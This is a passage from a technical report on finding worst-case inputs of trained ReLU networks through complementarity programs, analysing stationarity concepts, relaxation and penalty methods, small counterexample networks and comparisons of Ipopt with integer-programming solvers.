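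A similar failure occurs in training, where the weights are the variables. *An Inexact Augmented Lagrangian Algorithm for Training Leaky ReLU Neural Network* (Liu, Liu and Chen, 2022) gives a four-parameter network with a Clarke-stationary point where the loss is 2. A small change in one weight lowers the loss, and the global minimum is 0. The paper also reports that a penalty method by Cui and others (2020) reaches directionally stationary points in theory. Directional stationarity is the same kind of test as B-stationarity.

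Strong stationarity is what the solver's own optimality test amounts to. If $\nu_p$, $\nu_q$ and $\sigma$ are its nonnegative multipliers for $p \ge 0$, $q \ge 0$ and $pq \le 0$, then

$$\eta = \nu_p - \sigma q, \qquad \zeta = \nu_q - \sigma p.$$

At a biactive neuron the terms with $\sigma$ vanish, so $\eta$ and $\zeta$ are both nonnegative. At an active neuron $\zeta$ can be negative if $\sigma$ is large enough, and the same is true of $\eta$ at an inactive neuron. A feasible point therefore satisfies the exact KKT conditions of the program if and only if it is strongly stationary.

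But the test can reject a true minimum. The constant network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.002$ from the discussion of tolerances has its minimum at every $x$. At $x = 0$, the second neuron's multipliers must add up to $-1$, so they cannot both be nonnegative, as the test requires. MPCC-LICQ fails there because two neurons switch at the same point of a one-dimensional input.

### The claimed equivalence with the raw network

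In Theorem 2 of their preprint, Yang and colleagues claim that an input is stationary for the raw network exactly when the corresponding point of the complementarity program is strongly stationary. For the raw network, "stationary" means that zero is in the generalised gradient, which contains the slopes found arbitrarily close to the input and all their averages. The theorem assumes that the boundaries of the neurons with zero input are in general position. This assumption rules out networks such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, where two boundaries coincide.

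The function $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ meets this assumption, since it has only one neuron, and is a counterexample to the theorem. Its slopes near $x = 0$ are $0$ and $-1$, so its generalised gradient at $x = 0$ is the interval $[-1, 0]$. This interval contains zero, so $x = 0$ is stationary for the raw network, but as shown above, it is not strongly stationary.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The proof gives each biactive neuron a factor $\kappa$ between 0 (inactive) and 1 (active). If $g$ is the rate at which the objective changes with the neuron's output, the multipliers are

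$$\eta = (1-\kappa)g, \qquad \zeta = \kappa g.$$

Their product is never negative, which establishes C-stationarity. Strong stationarity also requires $g \ge 0$, and the proof does not show this. In the example, $g = -1$ and $\kappa = 0$.

The other half of the theorem, that strong stationarity implies stationarity of the raw network under the assumption, is correct. For a network with one hidden layer, replacing "strongly stationary" with "C-stationary" makes the whole theorem correct.

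In deeper networks, C-stationarity still implies stationarity of the raw network, but the converse can fail. The proof relies on the set of gradients obtained by varying the factors $\kappa$ being convex, and products of factors from different layers can make it nonconvex. For example, suppose one neuron in the first layer feeds two in the second, and the gradient is $(\kappa_2, \kappa_3, \kappa_1(\kappa_2 - \kappa_3))$. The factors can produce $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,0)$ but not their midpoint, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, because the third entry is zero whenever $\kappa_2 = \kappa_3$.

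Yang and colleagues published the work in a journal in December 2022. In the abstract, they still report that stationarity in the two formulations corresponds, but they don't name the kind of stationarity, so the verdict here applies to the preprint's theorem. The correction favours the complementarity program, because an exact KKT point of the program is a local minimum of the network, while the raw network can be stationary at points with an obvious descent direction.

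### Relaxing the product

In 2001, Stefan Scholtes proposed solving the program with $pq \le \tau$, then reducing $\tau$ and solving again from the previous solution. For one neuron, the relaxed constraints allow the region between the axes and the curve $pq = \tau$. This region has an interior, which the solver can enter from any point on the curve by lowering $p$ and $q$.

The multipliers show what happens as $\tau$ shrinks. On the curve, $p$ and $q$ are both positive, so their lower bounds are inactive and $\eta = -\sigma q$ and $\zeta = -\sigma p$. These are never of opposite sign, and if they converge, their limits are not either. A biactive limit of such points is therefore C-stationary, which is a weak guarantee. Consider

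$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The first neuron is always active, so the objective is $x + 1.5 - 3p$, which equals $1.5 - 2p - q$. The network's output rises from $0.5$ at $x = -1$ to $1.5$ at $x = 0$, then falls to $-0.5$ at $x = 1$. For every small $\tau$, the relaxed program has a stationary point at $p = \sqrt{\tau/2}$ and $q = \sqrt{2\tau}$. When $\tau = 10^{-4}$, this point is at $x \approx -0.007$. As $\tau$ shrinks, the stationary points converge to $x = 0$, where the output is highest. A method that keeps lowering the objective would rarely stop at one of these points, because each is a maximum along the curve, but the convergence theory does not rule it out.

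Jayswal and Kumar use a relaxation due to Kanzow and Schwartz, which allows every nonnegative pair in which at least one of $p$ and $q$ is at most $\beta$. This thickens the arms of the original L-shaped region. On the region's inner edge, the relaxed constraint can make one of $\eta$ and $\zeta$ negative but never both. Limits of stationary points are therefore M-stationary if MPCC-LICQ holds, so the peak in the last example cannot be such a limit, because its multipliers are $-2$ and $-1$.

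For $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, even an M-stationary point can have a descent direction. The relaxed program has a stationary point at $p = \beta$, $q = 2\beta$ for every small $\beta$, and as $\beta$ shrinks to zero these points converge to $x = 0$, where a descent direction exists. The multiplier of the relaxed constraint is $1/\beta$, which grows without bound. If it stayed bounded, the limit would be strongly stationary.

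Jayswal and Kumar solve the relaxed problem by adding penalties for violated constraints and using a differential equation to follow the gradient downhill. Their proof that this reaches an optimal solution requires the penalised objective to be convex near the end point, and there is no general reason to expect that in a nonconvex program.

### Penalising the product

Another approach removes the product constraints and minimises $f + \rho \sum_j p_j q_j$, where $\rho$ is a positive penalty weight. If $f$ is linear and $C$ is a box, all the remaining constraints are linear, so the KKT conditions hold at every local minimum without a further constraint qualification. At a biactive neuron, where $p_j = q_j = 0$, the penalty term $p_j q_j$ has zero gradient, so a stationary point where every product is zero is strongly stationary.

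The solver may also stop with positive products if $\rho$ is too small. For $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $\rho = 0.5$, it can stop at $x = 1$, $p = 1.5$ and $q = 0.5$, where the penalised objective is $-1.125$, below the true minimum of $-1$. At $x = 1$, raising $q$ does not lower the penalised objective if $\rho \ge 1$.

*Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) solves the penalised problem with a difference-of-convex algorithm. It rests on the identity

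$$\rho\, pq = \frac{\rho}{4}(p+q)^2 - \frac{\rho}{4}(p-q)^2.$$

Each iteration replaces the second square with its tangent at the current point and solves the resulting convex problem. To choose $\rho$, the method runs a random input through the network and solves the linear program for its activation pattern. From the solution it computes the ratio $-\zeta/p$ for each active neuron and $-\eta/q$ for each inactive one, and $\rho$ must be at least the largest of these ratios. For $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 1$, the ratio is 1, matching the calculation above. In the paper's experiments, setting $\rho$ to 1.2 to 2 times this bound produced solutions with zero products, but this is not guaranteed.

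A large weight can also prevent the solver from changing the activation pattern. Suppose the algorithm starts at $x = -0.5$ on $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $p = 0$ and $q = 0.5$. With $\rho = 1.2$, the first convex problem is solved at $x = 1$, the true minimum. With $\rho = 4$, its solution is the starting point, so the algorithm never moves. The starting point is also strongly stationary, because the network is flat to the left of zero, but the value there is $0$, compared with $-1$ at $x = 1$.

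Yang and colleagues' single constraint, $\sum_j p_j q_j \le 0$, still leaves no interior, so the constraint qualifications still fail. Its one multiplier replaces $n$ separate ones, plays the same role as $\rho$, and must be at least as large as the same ratios.

Liu and colleagues restore MFCQ with a different penalty, which lets a neuron's output exceed the correct value but penalizes the excess. Every feasible point of their training problem then satisfies MFCQ, but they prove only that the resulting KKT points are weakly stationary for the original complementarity problem.

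*DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) avoids the products. It starts from a decomposition by Awasthi and others (2024). If a neuron's input is $A - B$ with $A$ and $B$ convex, its output is $\max(A,B) - B$, which is also a difference of convex functions. Repeating this layer by layer gives $f = G - H$ for the whole network. Each iteration replaces $H$ with its tangent plane at the current input and minimises the resulting function. The tangent plane never exceeds $H$, so this function is never below $f$, and it equals $f$ at the current input. When $C$ is convex and only the objective contains the network, $f$ therefore cannot increase from one iteration to the next.

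Sreekumar and colleagues need one continuous variable and two linear inequalities per hidden neuron for this. They call the method a local heuristic and test it on problems such as resource allocation. They note that Awasthi and others had already applied the decomposition to adversarial margins. The method can stop at the same poor points as other methods. For $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 0$, $H$ is the ReLU, and its tangent may have any slope from 0 to 1. A positive slope sends the next iterate to $x = 1$, but with a slope of zero the method finds no improvement.

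### Sequential quadratic programming and interior points

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) solves a series of simpler problems, each with a quadratic model of the objective and linear approximations of the constraints. Roger Fletcher and Sven Leyffer, later one of Yang's co-authors, made the case in 2004 for applying it to complementarity programs. At a current point $(p_k, q_k)$, the linear approximation of $pq \le 0$ is

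$$q_k\, p + p_k\, q \le p_k q_k.$$

If the neuron is active, $q_k = 0$ and the linearized constraint becomes $q \le 0$, which keeps the neuron active during the step. An inactive neuron stays inactive for the same reason. With a linear $f$ and a box $C$, the rest of the program is linear, so an SQP step from a forward pass with no biactive neuron solves the linear program for the current activation pattern. The pattern can change only after a step has reached the border, where $p_k = q_k = 0$ and the linearized constraint becomes $0 \le 0$. The next step may then go to either side, or it may raise both variables and leave the feasible set, and the solver then has to restore feasibility.

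Interior-point solvers such as Ipopt keep $p$ and $q$ strictly positive instead. They turn each inequality into an equation with a positive slack variable and require that each slack times its multiplier equal a small positive number, which they gradually reduce. Each iteration linearises these conditions, solves a linear system for a Newton step and chooses the step length, as Li and colleagues describe. The slack for $pq \le 0$ would be $-pq$, which is negative whenever $p$ and $q$ are positive. Relaxing the constraint to $pq \le \tau$, with $\tau > 0$, changes the slack to $\tau - pq$, so strictly feasible points exist.

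Since both variables are positive, an interior-point solver can start without fixing an activation pattern, which can help. For example, at $x = -0.5$ with $\tau = 0.01$, the largest allowed $p$ is about $0.019$, and it grows with $x$. The relaxed version of $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ therefore slopes slightly down towards $x = 1$ where the network itself is flat. The slope shrinks with $\tau$, so whether the solver follows it depends on its starting point and on how quickly it tightens the constraints.

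### Optimality within one activation pattern

Li and colleagues suggest why the solver's bounds may be tight. Their Proposition 5.1 considers a solution at which no neuron is biactive and a constraint qualification holds for the problem with the activation pattern fixed. They state that such a solution is the global optimum for that pattern.

If no neuron is biactive, every unstable neuron is strictly active or strictly inactive, so the solution determines the activation pattern. With the pattern fixed, minimising a linear $f$ over an $\ell_\infty$ ball is a linear program, and any KKT point of a linear program is a global optimum. Over an $\ell_2$ ball, the fixed-pattern problem is convex, so a KKT point is again a global optimum of that problem.

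The linear program must include the sign constraints $z_j \ge 0$ for active neurons and $z_j \le 0$ for inactive ones. The formula for the fixed-pattern region in the appendix to *E-Globe* omits them. As written, it gives a minimum of $-1$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1,1]$ with the neuron fixed as active, although the true minimum is $0$.

The proposition compares the solution only with other inputs that have the same activation pattern, so the solution may not be globally optimal. For example, take the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$. An SQP method started at $x = -0.5$ keeps the second neuron inactive and moves to $x = -1$, where the output is $0.5$. This point has no biactive neuron and is optimal for its pattern, as the proposition says. But at $x = 1$, where the second neuron is active, the output is $-0.5$, so the solver has returned a positive upper bound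 for an unsafe network. Finding $f^*$ requires the best value over all patterns, and several unstable neurons can make the better pattern harder to find.

### What a small number of biactive neurons means

Li and colleagues also point to the small number of biactive neurons in their experiments, which they take as a sign that the program's landscape is often "benign", meaning that a local solver quickly finds a nearly optimal pattern. But counting constraints gives a simpler explanation for the small number.

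In the linear program for a fixed pattern, the $d$ inputs determine all the other variables. A vertex is a point where $d$ linearly independent constraints hold with equality, and a linear program on a bounded region always has an optimal solution at a vertex. Only two kinds of constraint are available. An input can be at the end of its allowed interval, in which case it is saturated, or an unstable neuron can have an input of exactly zero, in which case it is biactive. At any vertex, therefore,

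$$\text{saturated inputs} + \text{biactive neurons} \ge d,$$

with equality if the vertex is nondegenerate, meaning that no more than $d$ constraints are active there.

Li and colleagues' MNIST network has $d = 784$ inputs and 100 hidden neurons, so at least 684 pixels are saturated at a vertex even if every hidden neuron is biactive. If five are biactive, at least 779 pixels are saturated. The network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, has 3,072 inputs and 512 hidden neurons, so at least 2,560 inputs are saturated at a vertex.

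With no biactive neuron at all, the solution lies strictly inside its pattern's region, and only the box constrains it. If $a$ is the gradient of $f$ there and none of its entries is zero, the solution must be the corner

$$x^* = x_0 - \delta \operatorname{sign}(a).$$

A box has $2^d$ corners, and many of them may be local minima with very different values. In the one-input example above, both ends of the interval are local minima without biactive neurons, but only one shows that the network is unsafe. So although a small number of biactive neurons indicates that the solution lies at or near a corner of the box, that corner may still be a poor one.

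A solution is easier to check locally when few neurons are biactive. With five, solving at most 32 linear programs determines whether the point is a local minimum, and a small integer program over the same neurons can search for a better combination of their states. Neither check covers patterns in which any other neuron has switched.

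## Small networks on which local search misses the worst case

Whether a local solver misses the worst case depends on how the network, the starting point and the tolerance interact, which can be worked out by hand for small networks. The first three networks below were invented for this report and not trained on data, so they show how local search can behave but not how often it behaves that way.

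### One peak and two minima

Take the network

$$f(x) = 0.5 - 0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The network's output is $0.5$ at $x = 0$ and falls linearly on both sides, to $0.1$ at $x = 1$ and to $-0.3$ at $x = -1$. The network is therefore unsafe, with $f^* = -0.3$, but it also has a local minimum at $x = 1$, where the margin is positive.

Suppose PGD starts at $x = 0.5$ with a step size of $0.1$. The slope there is $-0.4$, so PGD moves right, reaches $x = 1$ after five steps and stays there. It would end at the same point with any other step size, because every step from a positive $x$ goes right.

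An SQP step on the complementarity program keeps the first neuron active and the second inactive, and moves to $x = 1$, where neither neuron is biactive. Both methods return an upper bound of $0.1$, which is valid but $0.4$ too high. Half of uniformly random starts give this result.

The peak at $x = 0$ is M-stationary, although it is the worst possible answer to a minimisation problem. The multipliers for the two neurons can be $(-0.4, 0)$ and $(-0.8, 0)$, and M-stationarity accepts any pair that contains a zero. Whether the peak is M-stationary depends on how we write the program. Since the two neurons have opposite inputs, we could instead use a single complementary pair with $x = p - q$ and minimise $0.5 - 0.4p - 0.8q$. The multipliers would then be $-0.4$ and $-0.8$, so the same point would be C-stationary but not M-stationary.

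### Starting with a large tolerance

Now relax each product to $pq \le \tau$, with no upper limits on $p$ and $q$. Both neurons lower the objective, so for a given $x$ the solver does best by making each output as large as the tolerance allows, which is $\tfrac12(z + \sqrt{z^2 + 4\tau})$ for a neuron with input $z$. The relaxed objective is then

$$0.5 + 0.2x - 0.6\sqrt{x^2 + 4\tau}.$$

Its derivative is zero where $\sqrt{x^2 + 4\tau} = 3x$, which gives $x = \sqrt{\tau/2}$. The function is concave, so this point is a peak. Raising $\tau$ moves the peak to the right, so more starting points lie on the side that leads to $x = -1$.

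| Tolerance $\tau$ | Position of the peak | Starts that lead downhill to $x = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.002 | 50.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |

For $\tau$ above 2, the only local minimum is at $x = -1$, so a solver that starts at $x = 0.5$ with $\tau = 4$ moves left. The relaxed objective at $x = -1$ is about $-2.17$, which is useless as a bound, but $x = -1$ remains a local minimum as $\tau$ shrinks. The solver is still there when $\tau$ reaches zero, and the network's output at that point is $-0.3$, a minimum that PGD missed from the same start.

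When $\tau$ is large, the square root hardly changes with $x$, so each neuron contributes roughly $z/2$ plus a constant. The slope of the relaxed network is therefore close to the average of the roof's two slopes, $(0.8 - 0.4)/2 = 0.2$, and has the same sign as the steeper side.

This could help a complementarity solver beat PGD, but it has not been established as the explanation for any published result. Li and colleagues suggest tolerances of at most $10^{-5}$, which would barely move the peak here. However, the effect depends on scale. If $x$ ranged only from $-r$ to $r$, a tolerance above $2r^2$ would remove the bad minimum, and $10^{-5}$ would be enough for $r$ below about $0.002$. An interior-point solver such as Ipopt can also violate its constraints in early iterations, so it might pass through points with much larger products than the final tolerance allows.

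Some evidence from another field suggests that the initial tolerance matters. *Solving mathematical programs with complementarity constraints arising in nonsmooth optimal control* (2023) varied both the initial tolerance and the rate at which the solver reduced it. The rate had a surprisingly small effect on overall success compared with the initial value. Success meant converging to an acceptable solution, which need not be the global minimum.

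In the single-pair version of the network, the peaks converge to a point that is only C-stationary, even though MPCC-LICQ holds there. This agrees with the theorem that *Relaxation schemes for mathematical programs with switching constraints* (2018) cites. It contradicts a remark in *CCOpt* (2026), which presents a solver that shrinks $\tau$ in this way. The remark cites work suggesting that such limits are M-stationary.

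### A network on which the large tolerance fails

Lowering the constant and adding a third neuron reverses the outcome:

$$f(x) = 0.3 - 0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 0.25).$$

To the right of zero, the output falls from $0.3$ to its global minimum of $-0.1$ at $x = 1$. To the left, it falls to $0.1$ at $x = -0.25$ and then stays level because the third neuron cancels the second.

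The third neuron raises the objective, so the solver has no reason to use its slack. The relaxed objective is

$$0.3 + 0.2x - 0.6\sqrt{x^2 + 4\tau} + 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 0.25).$$

For $\tau$ above 2, this decreases up to $x = -0.25$ and increases after it, so the only local minimum is at $x = -0.25$. That point remains a local minimum for every smaller $\tau$. The solver therefore finishes there from any starting point, with an upper bound of $0.1$, and misses the counterexample at $x = 1$. PGD finds that counterexample when started from $x = 0.5$.

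A large initial tolerance makes the result depend less on the starting point, but this helps only if the relaxed problem leads towards the right minimum.

### Choosing a starting point

Methods that choose a good starting point run into the same difficulty. In their engine-design problem, Yang and colleagues start the solver from the training inputs with the lowest predicted emissions among those that deliver the required torque. Suppose we likewise start from whichever of $x = -0.25$ and $x = 0.25$ has the lower output. On the roof network the outputs are $0.3$ and $0.4$, so we start on the left and reach the global minimum. On the ledge network they are $0.1$ and $0.2$, so we again start on the left, but the solver cannot lower the output from there.

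*Optimization over Trained Neural Networks: Taking a Relaxing Walk* (2024) presents Relax-and-Walk, which takes its starting points from linear relaxations. It then solves a linear program within the current linear region, takes a small step into the next region and repeats. On the roof network, the relaxation replaces $f$ by $-0.1 + 0.2x$. This line reaches its minimum of $-0.3$ at $x = -1$, so the first starting point is optimal. On the ledge network, the relaxation leads to $x = -0.25$, and the walk finds nothing better nearby. The method also solves relaxations with some activations fixed, and fixing the first neuron as active would lead it to $x = 1$.

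Another approach searches all the linear regions that meet at the current point. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method by Perakis and Tsiourvas that uses a small integer program to find the best solution across these regions. From $x = 0$ on the roof network, it would compare both sides and choose $-1$. It would not help from $x = 1$, because a point with no biactive neuron lies in only one region.

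*An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems* (Bunel, Hinder and colleagues, 2020) shows that the way a problem is written can also create poor local minima. Its example minimises $z$ subject to $s^2 - 1 \le z \le 1 - s^2$, with $s$ between $-1$ and $1$. This problem is convex, and its minimum is $-1$, at $s = 0$. To make the problem easier for PGD, the paper writes $z$ as a mixture of its two limits, with weight $\theta$ on the upper limit, so the objective becomes $(1 - 2\theta)(s^2 - 1)$. At $s = 1$ and $\theta = 0.8$ the new objective is $0$, and no small feasible change to $s$ or $\theta$ lowers it.

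Bunel and colleagues modify PGD so that it always escapes such points, which is possible because the original problem, a relaxation of the verification problem, is convex. The roof network's bad minimum, however, is a minimum of $f$ itself, so an exact reformulation has to keep it.

### Ten copies

Add up ten independent copies of the roof network, each with its own input:

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} f(x_i), \qquad -1 \le x_i \le 1.$$

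Each coordinate can end at $1$ or $-1$, so $F$ has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ local minima, one at each corner of the box. If $k$ coordinates end at $1$, the output is

$$0.1k - 0.3(10 - k) = 0.4k - 3.$$

The global minimum is $-3$, with every coordinate at $-1$. From a uniformly random start, each coordinate moves toward $-1$ with probability $1/2$, so coordinatewise descent reaches the global minimum with probability $1/1{,}024$. PGD behaves the same way because the sign of each partial derivative depends only on its own coordinate.

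Finding a counterexample is much easier. The output is negative whenever $k$ is 7 or less, and only $45 + 10 + 1 = 56$ corners have a larger $k$. A random start therefore ends at a counterexample with probability $968/1{,}024$, or about 95%.

With two starts, the chance of finding a counterexample is 99.7%. Reaching a 95% chance of finding the worst input requires about 3,070 starts. After 100 starts, the best value found is most likely $-2.6$, and the chance of having found the worst value, $-3$, is only 9%.

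*Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling* (2022) proposes sampling random inputs, fixing the activation pattern of each and solving the resulting linear program. This method would have the same odds on $F$, because each sampled pattern leads to one corner.

Shrinking $\tau$ from a value above 2 would find the global minimum of $F$ from any start, since the copies do not interact. For ten copies of the ledge network, the same procedure would always return $+1$, while ordinary descent from a random start would find a counterexample 38% of the time.

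### Any counterexample or the worst one

Any counterexample shows that a network is unsafe, but we need the worst one to measure how badly the network can fail or to judge how loose a lower bound is. An attack that is excellent at finding counterexamples can still be poor at finding the worst one.

Robust accuracy, the share of test images on which an attack fails, measures only whether the attack finds a counterexample. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that random restarts change this share only marginally. On $F$, too, restarts after the second run hardly change whether the attack finds a counterexample, although the best value keeps improving for thousands more runs.

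Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that they have found the worst case. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts Madry and colleagues' argument that PGD approximates the worst case reliably because its random starts reach similar losses. A network made of 784 copies of the roof network, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, is a counterexample. Runs from random starts reach an average output of $-78.4$ with a standard deviation of $5.6$, so nearly all end between $-95$ and $-62$, but the true minimum is $-235.2$. The runs agree because each one averages over hundreds of independent choices, about half of which are wrong.

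The two tasks coincide when counterexamples are rare. Adding $2.9$ to $F$ doesn't change the path of the search, but it raises the global minimum to $-0.1$ and every other local minimum to $0.3$ or above. The chance that the search ends at a counterexample therefore falls from 95% to $1/1{,}024$.

### Counterexamples hidden in trained networks

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have such rare counterexamples. To catch verifiers that wrongly declare a network safe, they needed unsafe networks that attacks cannot expose. For each of 26 small networks, they chose ten random inputs and planted a counterexample near the edge of the allowed set around each. One part of the training loss pushed the planted point into the wrong class, but only until the wrong class was ahead by $0.01$, because larger margins made the point easier to find. The other part trained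 the network to resist PGD.

Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived both PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. Of these 206, 157 were in fully connected or convolutional ReLU networks. The inputs had only 10 to 75 coordinates, so high dimension alone does not explain why the attacks failed. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distance from a planted point to a correctly classified one was below $0.001$, compared with perturbation radii of $0.2$ and $0.5$.

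*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the competition that later included the benchmark. These networks show that training can produce counterexamples that PGD misses, but they were deliberately trained to have them. Zhou and colleagues did not test a complementarity solver on these networks.

### Inputs that interact

The copies in $F$ are independent, so anyone who noticed this could solve each one separately. Interaction between inputs removes that shortcut. Consider four inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

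$$f = 7 - |x_1 - x_2| - 3|x_2 - x_3| - |x_3 - x_4| - 3|x_4 - x_1|,$$

where each absolute value takes two ReLUs. At $(0,0,1,1)$ the output is $1$, and moving any one input raises it. At $(0,1,0,1)$ the output is $-1$. Getting from one to the other requires changing the second and third inputs together.

This is a small case of a construction by Soltanalian, who assigns one input to each node of a graph and one absolute difference to each edge. Inputs of 0 and 1 divide the nodes into two groups, and the sum of the absolute differences counts the edges between the groups. Minimising the negative of this sum is the NP-hard problem MaxCut.

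Edge weights make even a local minimum hard to find. At a corner of the box, a local minimum is a division of the nodes into two groups that can't be improved by moving a single node to the other group. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) explains that finding one, a problem called LocalMaxCut, is hard for PLS, the class of search problems in which local optimality is easy to check. Most researchers believe that PLS-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time. When all edges have equal weight, a local minimum is easy to find, because each improving switch increases the number of edges between the groups by at least one, so the search makes at most as many switches as there are edges.

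Finding any counterexample can also be NP-hard, as the earlier reduction from 3-SAT showed. In Soltanalian's version, with $m$ clauses, an input of zeros and ones is a truth assignment, and the output is a third of the number of satisfied clauses. He sets the safety threshold at $19m/60$, so an assignment is a counterexample if it satisfies more than 95% of the clauses. A random assignment satisfies 87.5% on average. Finding a counterexample is hard because it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be satisfied completely from those where no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses.

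### Depth and the test for a local minimum

A network with one input and one hidden layer of $n$ neurons has at most $n + 1$ linear pieces, so checking the kinks and the two endpoints gives its exact minimum. Exhaustive search therefore solves the roof and ledge networks trivially. With $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons, enumerating all the pieces takes time of order $n^{hd}$. Froese and colleagues show that this running time is essentially the best possible, assuming 3-SAT takes exponential time.

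Minimizing a deep network's output can be hard even when the network has only one input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes formulas with $m$ clauses in networks that have one input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons in each layer. It is NP-hard to tell whether such a network's minimum is zero or at least roughly $m/8$. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time local method therefore misses the minimum by about $m/8$ on some of these networks.

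It is also hard to tell whether local search has reached a local minimum. Tian and So (2025), in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions*, prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether a given point is a local minimum of a piecewise linear function written as a difference of two convex ones. So there is probably no general shortcut for checking a point with $b$ biactive neurons, which takes $2^b$ linear programs. Even testing for Clarke stationarity, a weaker property, is NP-hard.

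Tian and So also recall a limit on the subgradient method, a relative of PGD that steps along the gradient instead of its sign. For any number of steps, step size and starting point, there is a piecewise linear function of two variables on which the method does not come near a stationary point within that many steps.

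## Experiments against integer programming

On a trained network, we can measure how far a local solution falls short only if another method has found the true optimum. MIP solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi can find the optimum when the network is small, so they are the usual baseline for the complementarity program.

### The closest image classified as zero

Yang and colleagues compared the two formulations on MNIST, but minimised a distance instead of a margin. Given an image of a digit, the solver searches for the closest image, in the Euclidean ($\ell_2$) norm, that the network classifies as zero. The network must also assign zero a probability at least 1.2 times that of any other digit, so zero's score must exceed every other score by at least $\log 1.2 \approx 0.18$.

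The experiments used ten trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons each, and ran 100 digits on every network. CPLEX solved the integer program and Ipopt the complementarity program, both with a one-hour limit. Both solvers started from an image that the network classified as zero, so they had a feasible starting solution.

| Hidden neurons | CPLEX time (s) | Ipopt time (s) | CPLEX average objective | Ipopt average objective | Proved optimal by CPLEX (of 100) |
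|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.79 | 1.80 | 100 |
| 40 | 76.9 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.77 | 100 |
| 100 | 3,078 | 22.9 | 2.16 | 2.18 | 16 |
| 20 + 20 | 106.1 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 100 |
| 40 + 40 | 3,100 | 4.4 | 1.90 | 1.77 | 16 |
| 60 + 60 | 3,513 | 14.3 | 6.85 | 1.88 | 5 |
| 100 + 100 | 3,600 | 57.0 | 54.83 | 1.78 | 0 |

The objectives are probably squared distances. Two images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can be at most $\sqrt{784} = 28$ apart, so an average distance of 54.83 is impossible. If the objectives are squared, a loss of 2% in the table is a loss of about 1% in distance.

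CPLEX proved every solution optimal on only three of the ten networks. On these, Ipopt's average objective was 0.6%, 1.1% and 1.7% above the true minimum. Yang and colleagues describe the usual loss as 1–2% and barely visible. They report that CPLEX almost always found the better image on the smaller networks, so Ipopt seldom reached the global minimum but usually stopped close to it. Where no neuron is biactive, the loss occurs only because Ipopt settles on an activation pattern whose best image is slightly farther away.

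On the single layer of 100 neurons, the two averages again differ by about 1%, but CPLEX proved only 16 solutions optimal. The true minimum may be lower than either average, so Ipopt's shortfall may be larger than this difference.

With two layers of 40, CPLEX still found the better image in most cases, but its average distance was worse than Ipopt's, so a few runs must have ended with very distant images. On the largest network, CPLEX improved on its starting image for only 42 of the 100 digits. On the three largest networks, it found the best image in 13 of 300 cases. At this size, Ipopt was therefore both faster and better at finding close images.

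Yang and colleagues also ran Ipopt on the raw network, which shows how much the complementarity constraints contribute. The raw version failed to improve on its starting image in 56 of 1,000 runs, whereas the complementarity version never failed. With two layers of 60 neurons, every raw run succeeded, but the average objective was worse, at 12.61 compared with 1.88 for the complementarity program.

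### Larger losses in engine design and oil production

In the engine-design problem, Ipopt's solutions to the complementarity program were up to 10% worse than the best known solutions. The problem is to plan a 25-minute drive that produces the required torque with the lowest emissions. The network makes a separate prediction of torque and emissions for each time step, but all the steps share one compression ratio. With 1,500 steps, even a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons requires 24,000 binary variables in the integer program.

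Without a good starting point, CPLEX beat Ipopt in only three instances, and by no more than 0.1%, so the large losses, including the 10%, must have been measured against some other run, such as one that started from good training inputs. Starting from those inputs usually gave Ipopt lower emissions and roughly halved its solving time, so much of the loss probably depends on where the solver starts.

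The problem's structure may also contribute. If the compression ratio is fixed, the time steps become independent of each other, as the ten copies of the roof network were, and each can end up in its own local minimum.

A third application maximises oil production from a group of wells, using ten networks with 520 hidden neurons in total. Yang and colleagues removed the problem's other binary variables by fixing which pipelines were open, and tested ten random choices. With shallow networks, CPLEX and both versions of Ipopt reached the same production to three decimal places every time. CPLEX took between 15 and 169 seconds, and the complementarity version took about two seconds or less.

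They then used deeper networks with the same total number of neurons. CPLEX found no feasible solution within an hour in any of the ten cases. The complementarity version still finished in under two seconds, but Ipopt on the raw network found higher production in five of the ten cases, by up to 5%. In the worst of these cases, the complementarity solution was therefore at least about 5% below the true optimum, which is unknown.

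### Minimising the margin on thirty small networks

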